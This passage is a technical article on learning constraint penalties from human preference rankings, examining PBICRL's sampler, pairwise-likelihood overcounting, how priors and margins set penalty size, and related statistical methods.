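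Agents trained on the posterior mean beat the best recording in all five Atari games. In Breakout, for example, the best recording scored 32 and the agent averaged 391. Using the MAP estimate instead made little difference in Breakout, but in the racing game Enduro the mean gave 488 points and the MAP estimate 135.

These tests scored policies and gave little information about the size of any one weight. Bayesian REX also fixes the length of the weight vector, so it can recover only ratios between weights and cannot express a penalty in the task's units.

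### The model behind PBICRL

Papadimitriou and Brown's method takes its unit from the known nominal reward. Its full name is Preference-Based Bayesian Inverse Constraint Reinforcement Learning (PBICRL), and its reward is

r(s) = (w_n + c ∘ w_p)·φ(s)

This is the earlier split into nominal and penalty weights, with the on-off variables written as c. Each variable is 1 if its feature is a constraint and 0 otherwise. The symbol ∘ multiplies these variables and the penalty weights entry by entry, so a 0 removes that feature's penalty exactly. Liu and colleagues classify PBICRL as a method for continuous states. It can handle them because it never solves a planning problem.

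A known nominal reward is a strong requirement. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats it as a limitation of this whole line of work, arguing that real preferences reflect a mixture of objectives that nobody has separated in advance. Its method therefore learns from preferences without assuming such a separation.

PBICRL also replaces the cumulative reward of each trajectory with its mean reward per step, because demonstrations differ in length. The mean does not penalize a path for its length, so it can change which of two paths is better. For example, suppose the only rewards are −1 for each step and the true orange penalty of 10. A clean path of 30 steps has a total of −30 and a mean of −1. A path of 15 steps, one of them in the orange region, has a total of −25 and a mean of about −1.67, so it is better by total but worse by mean. If a person judged by the true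 totals and preferred the crossing, that preference would push PBICRL's estimate of the orange penalty toward zero. This problem does not arise when all trajectories have the same length.

The last change concerns what the person has to do. Comparing every pair among 180 trajectories would take 16,110 questions. PBICRL instead asks the person to sort the trajectories into groups, such as good, bad and very bad. It then forms every pair whose members come from different groups and assumes that the person prefers the one from the better group. With R̄ for mean reward per step, the likelihood is the product over all these pairs of

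1/(1 + exp(−β[R̄(better) − R̄(worse)]))

The full version subtracts a margin from the better trajectory's reward to express how strong the preference is. Every margin is zero in the results below.

### One iteration of the sampler

Three invented trajectories illustrate the algorithm. The current guess is that orange and red are both constraints, with penalties of 5 and 8 per step, and β is 1.

| Trajectory | Group | Steps | Steps in a region | Mean nominal reward | Mean reward with penalties |
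|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good | 20 | None | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| B | Bad | 16 | 2 in orange | −0.625 | −1.25 |
| C | Very bad | 12 | 2 in red | −0.50 | −1.83 |

The model gives probabilities of 0.63 for A ≻ B, 0.76 for A ≻ C and 0.64 for B ≻ C. Their product, the likelihood of the current guess, is 0.308. An iteration then goes as follows:

1. The algorithm picks a feature at random, here the orange indicator, and proposes to switch its constraint off.
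2. Trajectory B no longer pays a penalty, so its mean reward rises from −1.25 to −0.625.
3. The probability of A ≻ B falls to 0.48, and that of B ≻ C rises to 0.77. The likelihood falls to 0.280.
4. The algorithm accepts the proposal with probability 0.280/0.308, or 0.91.

Other iterations leave the indicators unchanged and add Gaussian noise to one penalty weight. If the red penalty moves from 8 to 8.1, the likelihood rises to 0.311, and the algorithm always accepts the change. A fixed schedule determines which kind of change each iteration proposes.

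The acceptance rule compares only likelihoods, with no prior on the penalties, so only the data limit their size. While an indicator is off, its weight doesn't affect the likelihood, so the algorithm accepts every change to that weight and the weight drifts randomly. The steps are also small, since the noise in the point-mass task has a standard deviation of 0.1. Even if a chain accepted every increase in the red penalty and rejected every decrease, it would need about 2,500 proposals for that weight to raise it from 0 to 100.

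### Inferring where a constraint lies

The algorithm described so far is given the regions and infers only which ones carry a penalty and how large it is. A variant also infers a boundary. It assumes that the agent receives a penalty whenever its position z passes an unknown value ϑ, and it adds a third kind of proposal, which moves ϑ by a random amount.

Suppose the true boundary is at 8, with good trajectories stopping just short of it and bad ones running past it. If the current guess is ϑ = 6, both groups incur penalties between 6 and 8. Moving ϑ to 8 removes the penalties on good trajectories, while bad ones are still penalized for every step beyond 8, so the difference in penalty between the groups grows and the likelihood rises. If the guess is ϑ = 12, bad trajectories that turn back at 11 incur no penalty, and lowering ϑ improves the fit. The data therefore narrow the boundary down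 to the gap between the farthest point a good trajectory reaches and the places where bad trajectories spend time.

This variant saves less computation because the algorithm has to recount the steps beyond the boundary whenever ϑ changes. With 200 trajectories of 500 steps each, it has to check 100,000 positions for each new ϑ, but it still does no planning.

### Results without margins

In the point-mass task, Papadimitriou and Brown gave PBICRL 60 trajectories in each of three groups and averaged the results over five runs. They compared it with plain Bayesian preference learning, which uses the same Bradley-Terry likelihood and known nominal weights but has no indicators. PBICRL identified the two true constraints, and its weights were close to the true ones. The plain method also penalized the distance to the goal and the time spent before reaching it, although the true penalties for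 both were zero. The inferred weights improved as the number of trajectories per group rose from 20 to 60 to 100.

The indicators help because they let the sampler jump to a penalty of exactly zero, which random noise would almost never reach. They cannot have helped by fitting the rankings better, since the plain method can represent every reward function that PBICRL can. In effect, the indicators add an assumption that most features are not constraints. This assumption is sensible in this task, but it comes from the model, not from the rankings.

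The method identified the constraints more accurately than it estimated their severity. The red penalty was too small, and the gaps in average reward between the three groups had the wrong proportions. This happens because a ranking without margins gives the order of the trajectories but not the distances between them. In the example with three invented trajectories, if the red penalty is fixed at its true value of 100, the likelihood for the orange penalty peaks at about 66, although the true value is 10. At 66, trajectory B lies halfway between A and C, which separates it as clearly as possible from both, but it should be closer to A. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) describes a similar weakness in Bradley-Terry cost models trained on comparisons. They learn the order of the costs but can underestimate their average when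 a few trajectories are far worse than the rest.

Papadimitriou and Brown tested the variant that infers a boundary on two simulated running robots, HalfCheetah and Ant. The constraint began at position 8 for HalfCheetah, with a penalty of 50 per step, and at position 10 for Ant, with a penalty of 100. They compared the variant with inverse constraint learning (ICL), from *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022). ICL takes the nominal reward as known. It repeatedly trains a policy under the current constraint, then raises the cost of the policies found so far while keeping the average cost of the expert's demonstrations within a fixed budget. Its policies gradually come to resemble the expert's.

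| Task | Squared location error, ICL | Squared location error, PBICRL | Run time, ICL | Run time, PBICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 69.74 | 0.073 | 20,650 s | 3,298 s |
| Ant | 103.37 | 0.20 | 22,703 s | 3,165 s |

Taking square roots converts these errors to distances. PBICRL missed the boundary by roughly 0.3 units for HalfCheetah and 0.4 for Ant. ICL missed by 8.4 and 10.2 units, almost exactly the distance from the boundary back to position 0. Papadimitriou and Brown confirm that ICL tended to place the constraint near the starting states. PBICRL was also six to seven times faster, as expected, since ICL has to train a new policy in every round.

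The difference in accuracy reflects the data more than the algorithms. PBICRL received 100 trajectories labeled good and 100 labeled bad. ICL received 200 demonstrations, all presented as good, although some violated the constraint. Gaurav and colleagues had warned that, given flawed demonstrations, their method would probably learn some other constraint under which those demonstrations were optimal. In four synthetic tasks of their own, ICL had the lowest constraint error of the three methods they tested.

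A fairer test would give the labels to every method being compared. With them, even a simple rule might come close to PBICRL, such as putting the boundary just beyond the farthest point that any good trajectory reaches. The location error also doesn't measure severity, so a method could score perfectly on it while getting the penalties of 50 and 100 badly wrong.

PBICRL needs a fair number of labels too. The table gives its squared location error, with the standard deviation over five runs.

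| Trajectories per group | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50.68 ± 98.68 | 0.78 ± 0.54 |
| 50 | 0.13 ± 0.17 | 0.41 ± 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.073 ± 0.12 | 0.20 ± 0.29 |
| 200 | 0.017 ± 0.017 | 0.011 ± 0.009 |

With little data, the sampler may usually work and occasionally fail completely. The HalfCheetah result with 20 trajectories per group seems to fit this pattern better than a general loss of precision. Its mean of 51 and standard deviation of 99 would arise if four runs landed within about one unit of the boundary and the fifth missed by about 16. A user who ran the sampler once would not know whether it had worked.

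### How many judgements 10,800 pairs contain

Grouping saves the person a great deal of work. Sorting 180 trajectories into three groups of 60 takes 180 placements, which PBICRL turns into 3 × 60 × 60 = 10,800 pairs. But its likelihood multiplies the pairs' probabilities as though the person had judged each pair separately.

The pairs are far from independent because each trajectory appears in 120 of them. If the person carelessly puts one clean trajectory in the very bad group, that one mistake produces 60 pairs in which a bad trajectory is ranked above a clean one. The likelihood counts these as 60 independent mistakes, so together they become strong evidence that the orange region is harmless.

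Suppose each group consists of 60 near-copies of one trajectory (A, B or C) from the worked example. With one copy of each, the algorithm accepted a proposal to switch off the orange constraint with probability 0.91. With 60 copies, every pair occurs 3,600 times, so the acceptance probability falls to 0.91 to the power of 3,600, or about 10⁻¹⁴⁷. The copies add almost no information about the orange region, but they move the posterior from near indifference to virtual certainty.

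Repeating trajectories also changes the apparent evidence about the size of the red penalty. With the orange penalty at its true value of 10, one copy of each trajectory favours a red penalty of 100 over one of 50 by a factor of about 1.001. With 60 copies of each, the factor is about 90. Most of the apparent support for the larger penalty would then come from how the algorithm counts pairs.

Statisticians know this problem from composite likelihoods, which multiply the probabilities of overlapping parts of the data. Cooley, Davison and Ribatet (2009), in *Bayesian Inference from Composite Likelihoods, with an Application to Spatial Extremes*, simulated measurements at 20 locations and computed one posterior from the full likelihood and another from all pairs of locations. The peaks of two such posteriors converge as the data grow, but the pairwise posterior was "much too concentrated" because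 it used each measurement repeatedly. PBICRL's reported weights come from the peak, so this excess concentration matters less for them than for any statement about how certain they are.

One correction Cooley and colleagues propose multiplies the log-likelihood by a constant below 1. The constant depends on how much the slope of the log-likelihood varies between independent data sets, compared with how much it would vary if the pairs were independent. *Fast and Accurate Node-Age Estimation Under Fossil Calibration Uncertainty* (2025) applies such a weight to a pairwise likelihood for dating branches of evolutionary trees. One person sorting one set of trajectories provides only one data set, so estimating the constant for PBICRL would require several people, several sets or some form of resampling.

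Developers of language models met a similar difficulty. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), people ranked between 4 and 9 answers to each prompt, so each ranking gave up to 36 pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that pairs from the same prompt are highly correlated, and that a reward model overfits if training mixes them freely with pairs from other prompts. Keeping the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses prevents this, because each ranking then counts once however many pairs it contains. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) converts scientists' ratings of five hypotheses into comparisons and leaves out some pairs, also to prevent overfitting. Averaging the losses would give too little weight to the data in PBICRL, because the sorting of 180 trajectories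 would count only as much as a single comparison.

It is better to compute the probability of the sorting itself. In the model with Gumbel errors, each trajectory can have a single error that affects all its comparisons. The person then produces this sorting if every good trajectory seems better to them than every bad one, and every bad one seems better than every very bad one. The probability of this is a sum over all orderings consistent with the groups, which Ma and colleagues show reduces to one ordinary integral for each boundary between groups. A computer can evaluate these integrals quickly, whereas adding up the orderings individually would be infeasible, since 60 trajectories have about 10⁸² possible orders.

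For two groups of 60 trajectories, with equal rewards within each group, the pairwise likelihood favours a reward gap of 5 between the groups over a gap of 4 by a factor of about 10¹⁸. The likelihood of the sorting itself favours it by a factor of about 15. On a log scale, using all pairs therefore overstates the evidence roughly fifteenfold in this example.

Correct counting would make PBICRL's posterior more accurate, but it would not limit how large the worst penalty can be. In the point-mass task, only the very bad trajectories enter the red region, so a larger red penalty always makes the person's sorting more probable, however the likelihood counts it. Earlier, answers in which a person preferred a violation to a long enough detour limited the orange penalty to about 9. A person can't give such answers when the groups separate clean trajectories from violating ones.

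## How prior assumptions set the size of a penalty

Statisticians call this problem separation. It arises in logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, when the predictors divide the outcomes perfectly. *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression* (Ghosh, Li and Mitra, 2015) gives the example of a study in which every infected person is over 25 and every uninfected person is under 25. The larger the estimated effect of age, the better the model fits, so no finite estimate is best.

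The Bradley-Terry model is a logistic regression whose predictors are the feature differences between two trajectories. The data are separated if the penalties can keep growing in some direction without making any of the person's answers less probable. A known nominal reward does not prevent this, because it adds only a fixed amount to each reward difference, which a large enough penalty outweighs.

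A flat prior, which treats every value as equally probable, doesn't help either. *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons* (Whelan, 2017) considers sports teams that each have an unknown strength. Under a flat prior, the posterior peaks at the maximum-likelihood solution. It is a proper distribution only if, for every way of dividing the teams into two sets, each set has won at least one game against the other, a condition Ford published in 1957. Sorting trajectories into ranked groups breaks this condition because no trajectory in a worse group ever beats one in a better group.

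### One hundred answers, three severities

Suppose a person answers 100 questions. Each question offers two trajectories with the same nominal reward, one of which violates a constraint once, and the person always prefers the clean one. With β = 1, the likelihood of a penalty p is (1 + e^(−p))^(−100), which rises towards 1 as p grows. A normal prior centred on zero with standard deviation σ produces a peak, at the value of p that satisfies

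p(1 + e^p) = 100σ²

| Prior on the penalty | MAP estimate | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Normal, standard deviation 10 | 7.2 | 11.4 |
| Normal, standard deviation 100 | 11.4 | 83 |
| Flat | None | None |

The same answers give a different estimate of the penalty under each of the three priors. A robot that plans with the MAP estimate would violate the constraint to gain 9 units under the first two priors but not under the third. The answers are some evidence against the smallest estimate, since they are 28 times more probable with a penalty of 7.2 than with a penalty of 3.4. But they are only 7% more probable with a penalty of 11.4 than with 7.2. The posterior mean depends on the prior even more than the MAP estimate does.

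The estimated penalty would still depend on the prior if there were more answers of the same kind. With n comparisons, the right-hand side of the equation becomes nσ², so 10,000 unanimous answers under a prior standard deviation of 10 give the same MAP estimate as 100 under a standard deviation of 100. Counting overlapping pairs as independent, as PBICRL does, would have the same effect on this estimate as widening the prior.

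Many preference methods include such a prior implicitly. An ℓ2 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the training loss, is equivalent to a normal prior centred on zero. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses one with a coefficient of 0.001 to train the reward models that help choose its questions. If a developer applied that coefficient to the average loss in the example above, the estimate would be 4.7 whether the person had answered a hundred questions or a million, because the equivalent prior narrows as the data grow and exactly offsets the effect of the extra answers.

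### What a known reward, a sign or a bound can fix

The strongest prior in constraint inference is the assumption that the nominal reward is known, although papers seldom describe it as a prior. It fixes the task weights, so no evidence can change them or the unit they set for measuring the penalties.

Setting the wrong living cost in this prior does much less damage than leaving something out. If a person finds one crossing as bad as four steps of delay, the penalty is four times the living cost. A designer who sets the living cost to 1 infers a penalty of 4, and one who sets it to 2 infers 8. Both robots will behave alike, provided that each plans with the living cost used in its inference. Now suppose the living cost is 1 and the detour also has a smoother floor, worth 3 units to the person, but the nominal reward ignores floors. The true penalty is then 1, but the algorithm still infers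 4, and the robot will avoid the region as though the penalty were 4 even where all the floors are the same.

Because PBICRL can attach a penalty to any feature, including the living cost, it can correct a wrong task weight, but it cannot correct for a feature that nobody measured.

A sign restriction is a weaker assumption. The designer may know that breaking a rule never earns a bonus. Papadimitriou and Brown start from a Lagrangian whose multiplier can only penalize, but their printed algorithm never checks the sign of a weight. With separated data, a sign restriction would change little, because it excludes only values that the answers already make improbable and sets no upper limit on the penalty.

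The prior has a larger effect when a constraint has no data. A normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 treats a bonus and a penalty as equally likely, so an agent that maximises expected reward ignores the constraint. If the designer restricts that prior to penalties, the mean penalty becomes about 8. The agent will then give up almost 8 units of reward to avoid a region that no demonstration or comparison has involved.

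Bounds on a penalty can determine its size as well as limit it. Liu and colleagues formally define the problem with costs that are positive and below some finite maximum. If a designer assigns equal prior probability to every penalty up to that maximum, the MAP estimate from separated data is the maximum itself, so the designer has in effect set the severity by hand.

Fixing the length of the weight vector, as Bayesian REX does, keeps every weight finite, but the penalty can still be infinite relative to the task weights. Rescaling the true weights of the point-mass task to length 1 gives a red penalty of about 0.995 and a living cost of about 0.01, which preserves their ratio of 100. For the 100 unanimous comparisons, however, in which only the violation differs, the likelihood is highest when the violation has a weight of 1 and every task feature has a weight of 0.

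### Which features carry a penalty at all

PBICRL's on-off variables express a different kind of prior knowledge, that some features have no penalty. The usual statistical tool for this is a spike-and-slab prior, which puts a lump of probability at exactly zero (the spike) and spreads the rest over a broad distribution (the slab). According to *Spike-and-Slab Meets LASSO* (2020), a review, statisticians often consider this form the "gold standard" when only a few effects matter. *Spike and slab variable selection* (2005) stresses selective shrinkage, in which small effects shrink towards zero while large ones stay almost as they are. Constraints of unequal severity need selective shrinkage because a single normal prior narrow enough to remove a spurious penalty on the living cost would also shrink a red penalty of 100.

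*A Review of Bayesian Variable Selection Methods* (O'Hara and Sillanpää, 2009) compares several ways of fitting such priors. The simplest, which Kuo and Mallick proposed in 1998, expresses each effect as an indicator times a weight, with independent priors on the indicator and the weight. PBICRL multiplies its indicators and penalty weights in the same way. The user of this form must choose the prior probability that a feature matters and the width of the slab.

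O'Hara and Sillanpää warn that giving each feature a prior probability of one half only appears neutral. Every combination of features is then equally probable, but the prior favours including about half the features because more combinations are near that size. PBICRL gives all combinations of indicators equal prior weight because its acceptance rule has no term for them. With the four features of the point-mass task, the expected number of constraints is two, which happens to be correct. With 100 candidate features, the expected number would be 50, and the prior probability of 30 or fewer would be below one in 10,000. A designer who expects few constraints therefore needs a prior that favours small numbers of them.

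Making the slab very wide causes the method to discard mild constraints, even if the designer only meant to avoid prejudging their severity. Suppose the comparisons point to a penalty of 2 with a standard error of 1, and the prior probability of a constraint is one half. With a normal slab of standard deviation 1, the posterior probability that the constraint exists is 66%. It falls to 42% with a standard deviation of 10 and to 7% with 100. A very wide slab puts most of its probability on penalties far larger than the data support, so a penalty of exactly zero explains the data better.

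Malsiner-Walli and Wagner (2018), in *Comparing Spike and Slab Priors for Bayesian Variable Selection*, call the choice of slab critical. They simulated 100 data sets of 40 observations each, with three strong effects of size 2, three weak effects of size 0.2 and three effects of zero. With independent predictors, all five priors they tested found the strong effects in every data set. Each weak effect passed the usual threshold, a posterior probability above one half, in only 23 to 38 of the 100 data sets, and each zero effect passed it in 8 to 26. The priors that found more weak effects also tended to include more false ones. A similar trade-off is likely for constraints. The method should find a major rule easily but may have difficulty telling a minor rule from no rule.

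Estimating a penalty from the same data that selected it also biases the estimate upward. O'Hara and Sillanpää point out that effects that look large by chance are the most likely to pass selection, so the estimated sizes of selected effects are too large on average. Averaging over both states of the indicator, with a penalty of zero when the constraint is absent, corrects for this. If a constraint has a 60% probability of existing and an average penalty of 5 when it does, the overall average is 3. PBICRL instead reports the most probable indicators and weights, so it doesn't make this correction.

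### A sampler with no prior

In the Kuo and Mallick method, the sampler keeps drawing a weight from its prior while the weight's indicator is off, because the data don't affect the weight then. With a vague prior, most draws are far from any value that would fit the data, so the sampler rarely switches the indicator back on. O'Hara and Sillanpää left one version with vague priors out of their comparison on simulated data because they found it too unstable.

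This problem is more extreme in PBICRL, because its weights have no prior and drift freely while their indicators are off. With steps of 0.1, a weight typically moves about 10 units in 10,000 proposals. If a mild constraint has a true penalty of 2 and its weight has drifted to a penalty of 15 or a bonus of 8, switching the indicator on would make the person's answers much less probable, so the sampler will usually reject the switch. A random walk on an unbounded line eventually comes back, but its expected return time is infinite. Any proper prior on the weight would keep it within a finite range.

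O'Hara and Sillanpää describe a remedy that leaves the posterior unchanged. While the indicator is off, the sampler draws the weight from a "pseudo-prior", a distribution that the user places near the values likely to fit. Malsiner-Walli and Wagner's sampler instead averages over all possible weights before updating each indicator, using a formula that works for linear regression but not directly for a logistic likelihood. Ghosh and colleagues note that samplers like theirs, which add auxiliary variables to make logistic regression tractable, usually extend to priors with a spike at zero.

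Papadimitriou and Brown call PBICRL's result a MAP estimate, but without a prior it is a maximum-likelihood estimate over the region the chain has visited. This is harmless if the penalty's likelihood has a peak and the chain reaches it. The likelihood of the red penalty in the point-mass task has no peak, so the size of its finite estimate must come from something other than the rankings, such as the random starting value, the step size or the number of iterations.

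### Borrowing a severity from elsewhere

If the current data can't limit the size of a penalty, information from another source might, and the most direct source is an earlier task. A power prior raises the likelihood of the earlier data to a power between 0 and 1 and uses the result as the prior for the new task, so each old observation counts as a fraction of a new one.

Suppose that, in an earlier task, the same person answered 40 questions in which avoiding one violation lowered the nominal reward by 8, and chose the violation half the time. This implies a penalty of 8. Combining these answers with the 100 unanimous ones gives an estimate of 8.0, with a standard error of 0.3. If each old answer counts for only a hundredth of a new one, the estimate is 8.3, with a standard error of about 2.8. Discounting the old answers makes the estimate less certain but barely changes it, because the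 new answers contain almost no information about penalties above 5. If the person's view of the rule has changed between tasks, for example because children now use the room, the new answers may not reveal it.

The size of a penalty can also come from a direct statement of how bad unseen behaviour is. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that must choose between two doors. One hides gold, worth 10, and the other a tiger, worth −100. The agent can listen at the doors first, for a reward of −1. The expert already knows where the tiger is and never listens, so no number of expert demonstrations can show how bad listening is.

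Their method combines the demonstrations with three assumptions. It starts from a normal prior on the reward weights, and the width of this prior controls how far the demonstrations can move the weights. It then rescales the inferred rewards to run from −100 to 10, and finally gives listening a reward drawn from a prior that the designer specifies. In the experiments, the agent listened more as the designer made listening more attractive. It began to guess when listening was unattractive enough, and it never opened a door when listening was as good as the gold.

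In this problem, the stated penalty for listening can be quite wrong without changing the behaviour. Opening a door at random gives an average reward of −45. If listening is perfectly reliable and there is no discounting, listening once is better than guessing as long as the penalty is below 55. This threshold depends on the lower bound of −100, which Vuorio and colleagues describe as arbitrary, though they chose it to reflect how undesirable failure is. With a lower bound of −10, guessing would give an average reward of 0, and listening would be worthwhile only if the penalty were below 10. Vuorio and colleagues leave the design of priors for particular problems to practitioners.

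*Residual Reward Models* (2025) starts with a whole reward function as its prior and adds a correction learned from preferences. The prior reward came from a simple proxy, imitation of demonstrations or a language model. All three reduced the amount of feedback that simulated robots needed. The language model's reward worked best for manipulating objects but led to slower learning than the proxy for a walking four-legged robot. These experiments measured success rates and returns, so they don't show whether the prior rewards had penalties of the right size.

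Language models can also supply the prior distribution. *AutoElicit* (2024) prompts a model with 100 different descriptions of a task to get priors on the weights of a linear predictor, then combines those priors into a mixture. A designer could use the same method to estimate how much worse it is for a delivery robot to hit a person than a plant pot, without collecting any examples of violations.

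Zou and Liu (2026) give reasons for caution in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, which tested priors from Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on small regression problems, such as predicting New York house prices. Centring the prior on a model's suggestion clearly helped on one of four benchmarks, where it cut the prediction error by 5.8% compared with the best conventional prior. It helped marginally on two and increased the average error on the fourth. On 18 further problems, it helped on six and hurt on four.

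The average of 20 answers was no more accurate than one answer. The errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rephrased prompts and the two companies' models, so a designer who treated 20 similar answers as independent would become confident in a shared mistake. The models' stated uncertainty was also unreliable.

Zou and Liu keep the suggested value but give the prior around it the width that makes the data most probable. In their regressions, this reduced the harm from a wrong suggestion to a quarter of the harm under a prior with unit variance. It would not work for separated comparisons. If the model's suggested penalty is 8, the 100 unanimous answers are most probable when the width is zero, so the estimate is exactly 8. If the suggested penalty is 3, the answers keep becoming more probable as the prior widens, so no finite width maximizes their probability.

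They also tested a mixture of priors, weighted by how well each predicts the data, and found it safer than accepting or rejecting a suggestion outright. In the separated example, however, the weights would slightly favour a suggestion of 80 over one of 8. When the data set no upper limit on a penalty, they also cannot show that a suggested value is too high.

### Weakly informative priors

A designer with no such source still needs a prior. Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008) propose a wide but not unlimited one in *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models*. They first put the predictors on a common scale, then give each coefficient a Cauchy prior, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails, centred on zero with a scale of 2.5. They reason that a typical change in one predictor rarely shifts the log-odds by more than 5, which is enough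 to move a probability from 0.5 to 0.99.

Such a prior gives a finite estimate even when the data are separated. In the example of 100 unanimous answers, the estimate is 5.8. The common alternative is to drop predictors until the fit becomes stable, but Gelman and colleagues point out that this tends to remove the strongest ones. In constraint inference, this could mean deleting the red region from the model because everyone avoids it. Gelman and colleagues also found that Cauchy priors gave better predictions than normal priors in tests on a collection of data sets. They suspect that real effects are mostly small and occasionally large, which is also a reasonable guess about the severity of rules.

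The Cauchy prior's heavy tails are a drawback for an agent that plans with the posterior mean. Ghosh and colleagues prove that if one predictor separates the data on its own, as the violation count does in the example, its coefficient has no posterior mean under independent Cauchy priors. In one of their simulations, the running average showed no sign of converging after a million samples, whereas under normal priors it converged quickly. They recommend lighter tails, and found that normal priors gave more reasonable coefficients and competitive predictions. But lighter tails can rule out the true penalty. A Cauchy prior with scale 2.5 gives a 1.6% probability to a coefficient larger than 100 in size, whereas a normal prior with standard deviation 2.5 makes the true red penalty practically impossible.

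The main objection to weakly informative priors is that they put the designer's view of severity into the result. The limit of 5 on the log-odds is a generalisation from ordinary regression problems, and grave rules are natural exceptions to it. For example, if one route involves the robot injuring someone, hardly anyone would choose it in even one comparison out of a thousand. The rescaling can also change the penalty without the designer noticing. For a count, such as the number of steps in a forbidden region, the prior scale for the penalty per step is 2.5 divided by twice the standard deviation of the count. If that standard deviation is 2 in one collection of trajectories and 20 in another, the prior scale is ten times smaller in the second, although the rule is the same.

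The objection is correct, but it applies to every method that returns a finite penalty from separated data, including those where the choice is implicit in a bound, a regularisation coefficient or a stopping time. An explicit prior at least lets other people see the assumption and change it. A researcher can report the estimate under several priors alongside the range that the likelihood alone supports. In the example, an approximate 95% interval runs from 3.9 to infinity, which shows that the person's answers set only the lower limit and that any finite upper limit comes from the designer.

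Some designers may want a large prior penalty for safety, whatever they believe about the rule. With a standard deviation of 100, the posterior mean of 83 would keep the robot from almost any violation but lead it to take some very long detours. O'Hara and Sillanpää hold that a prior should summarise what the analyst believes before seeing the data. On that view, a designer who considers an unnecessary violation worse than an unnecessary detour should build this preference into the robot's planning and have the prior reflect only how much they believe the violation matters.

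## How margins carry the strength of a preference

When the answers set no upper limit on a penalty, the designer has to assume something about it. The person who gave the answers often knows whether one trajectory is slightly worse than another or far worse, but a plain comparison records both cases in the same way. A margin includes the strength of the preference in the likelihood.

### What a complete ranking leaves open

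Papadimitriou and Brown illustrate the problem on a 3-by-3 grid with grey, orange and red cells. Path τ₁ is good, τ₂ enters the orange area and is bad, and τ₃ enters the red area and is slightly worse than τ₂. A person compares each pair and answers τ₁ ≻ τ₂, τ₂ ≻ τ₃ and τ₁ ≻ τ₃. They ran plain Bayesian preference learning 100 times on these answers, and the average weights did not reflect how much better τ₁ is than the other two.

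As in the earlier example with trajectories A, B and C, the likelihood favours equal spacing. Let σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), let a be the reward gap between τ₁ and τ₂, and let b be the gap between τ₂ and τ₃. With β = 1, the likelihood is σ(a)σ(b)σ(a + b). Suppose the two gaps add up to 3 and the person thinks the first is twice the second, so a = 2 and b = 1. Equal gaps of 1.5 make the answers about 4% more probable than the true gaps do. If the person gives the same three answers a hundred times, the factor in favour of equal gaps grows from 1.04 to about 42. Occasional reversals between τ₂ and τ₃ would show that this gap is the smaller one, but a person who answers consistently never produces them.

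### From face recognition to preferences

The remedy comes from face recognition. A network turns a photograph into a vector f and scores each known person k by the product W_k·f, which equals |W_k||f| cos θ_k, where θ_k is the angle between the two vectors. A softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Additive Margin Softmax for Face Verification*, rescale both vectors to length 1, multiply the cosines by a constant s, which they set to 30, and subtract a margin m from the cosine of the correct person y during training:

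exp(s(cos θ_y − m)) / [exp(s(cos θ_y − m)) + Σ_{k≠y} exp(s cos θ_k)]

The correct cosine now has to exceed another by m to reach even odds with it, so training pushes different people's photographs further apart. On a benchmark with a million distractor faces, a margin of 0.35 gave 72.5% correct identifications, against 45.3% for the ordinary softmax. The rescaling matters because cosines can differ by at most 2, so a margin of 0.35 is a definite share of that range. Wang, Liu and colleagues warn that without rescaling, a margin does not necessarily produce a large angle.

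Papadimitriou and Brown subtract m/(|W||f|) from the cosine instead. The lengths then cancel, and the score itself falls by m. If the two trajectories are the classes, with scores βR̄_i and βR̄_j, and the person prefers τ_i, the formula becomes

P(τ_i ≻ τ_j) = exp(βR̄_i − m) / [exp(βR̄_i − m) + exp(βR̄_j)] = σ(β(R̄_i − R̄_j) − m)

R̄ is the mean reward per step, as before, and each pair of groups has its own margin m. With a margin, the odds are even when the preferred trajectory's mean reward is higher by m/β, rather than when the two rewards are equal. PBICRL doesn't fix the length of its penalty weights, so the sampler can satisfy any margin by making the penalties larger.

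This formula is no longer a complete model of a two-way choice. If two trajectories have equal rewards and the margin is 3, each answer has a probability of about 5%. One interpretation of the remaining 90% is the probability that the person would call the pair a tie. Rao and Kupper proposed a model of this kind in 1967, and *TODO* (2024) uses their form of the Bradley-Terry model to train language models on comparisons that allow ties. The margin is then the reward gap at which a person has an even chance of stating a preference.

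### What a margin does to a penalty

The example with 100 unanimous answers shows the size of the effect. Each answer preferred a clean trajectory to one with a single violation, and nothing else differed. A margin of m replaces the probability σ(βp) with σ(βp − m), which shifts the whole likelihood curve to the right by m/β. With β = 1 and a normal prior of standard deviation s₀ centred on zero, the MAP penalty satisfies

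p(1 + e^(p−m)) = 100s₀²

| Prior standard deviation | MAP penalty, no margin | MAP penalty, margin of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 11.4 | 14.2 |

The margin raises the estimate almost one for one, although the person's 100 choices are the same in both columns. The lower end of the approximate 95% interval rises from 3.9 to 6.9, while the upper end remains infinite. The data are still separated, so the prior still determines where the estimate stops.

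In PBICRL, the margin's effect also depends on trajectory length, because the margin applies to mean reward per step. In the earlier example with three invented trajectories, the very bad one spends 2 of its 12 steps in the red region, so each unit of red penalty lowers its mean reward by a sixth of a unit. With the orange penalty at 10, the bad and very bad trajectories are at even odds when the red penalty is about 8. A margin of 2.9 raises that penalty to about 26, an increase of 17. If the very bad trajectory had 120 steps, two of them red, the same margin would add 174.

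### Tuning the margins to a stated ratio

Few people could say whether a margin should be 2.9 or 3.5, so Papadimitriou and Brown ask for something simpler. The person says how the gap between one pair of groups compares with the gap between another. The method then searches for margins that reproduce the answer:

1. Choose several candidate sets of margins.
2. Run the whole inference once for each set.
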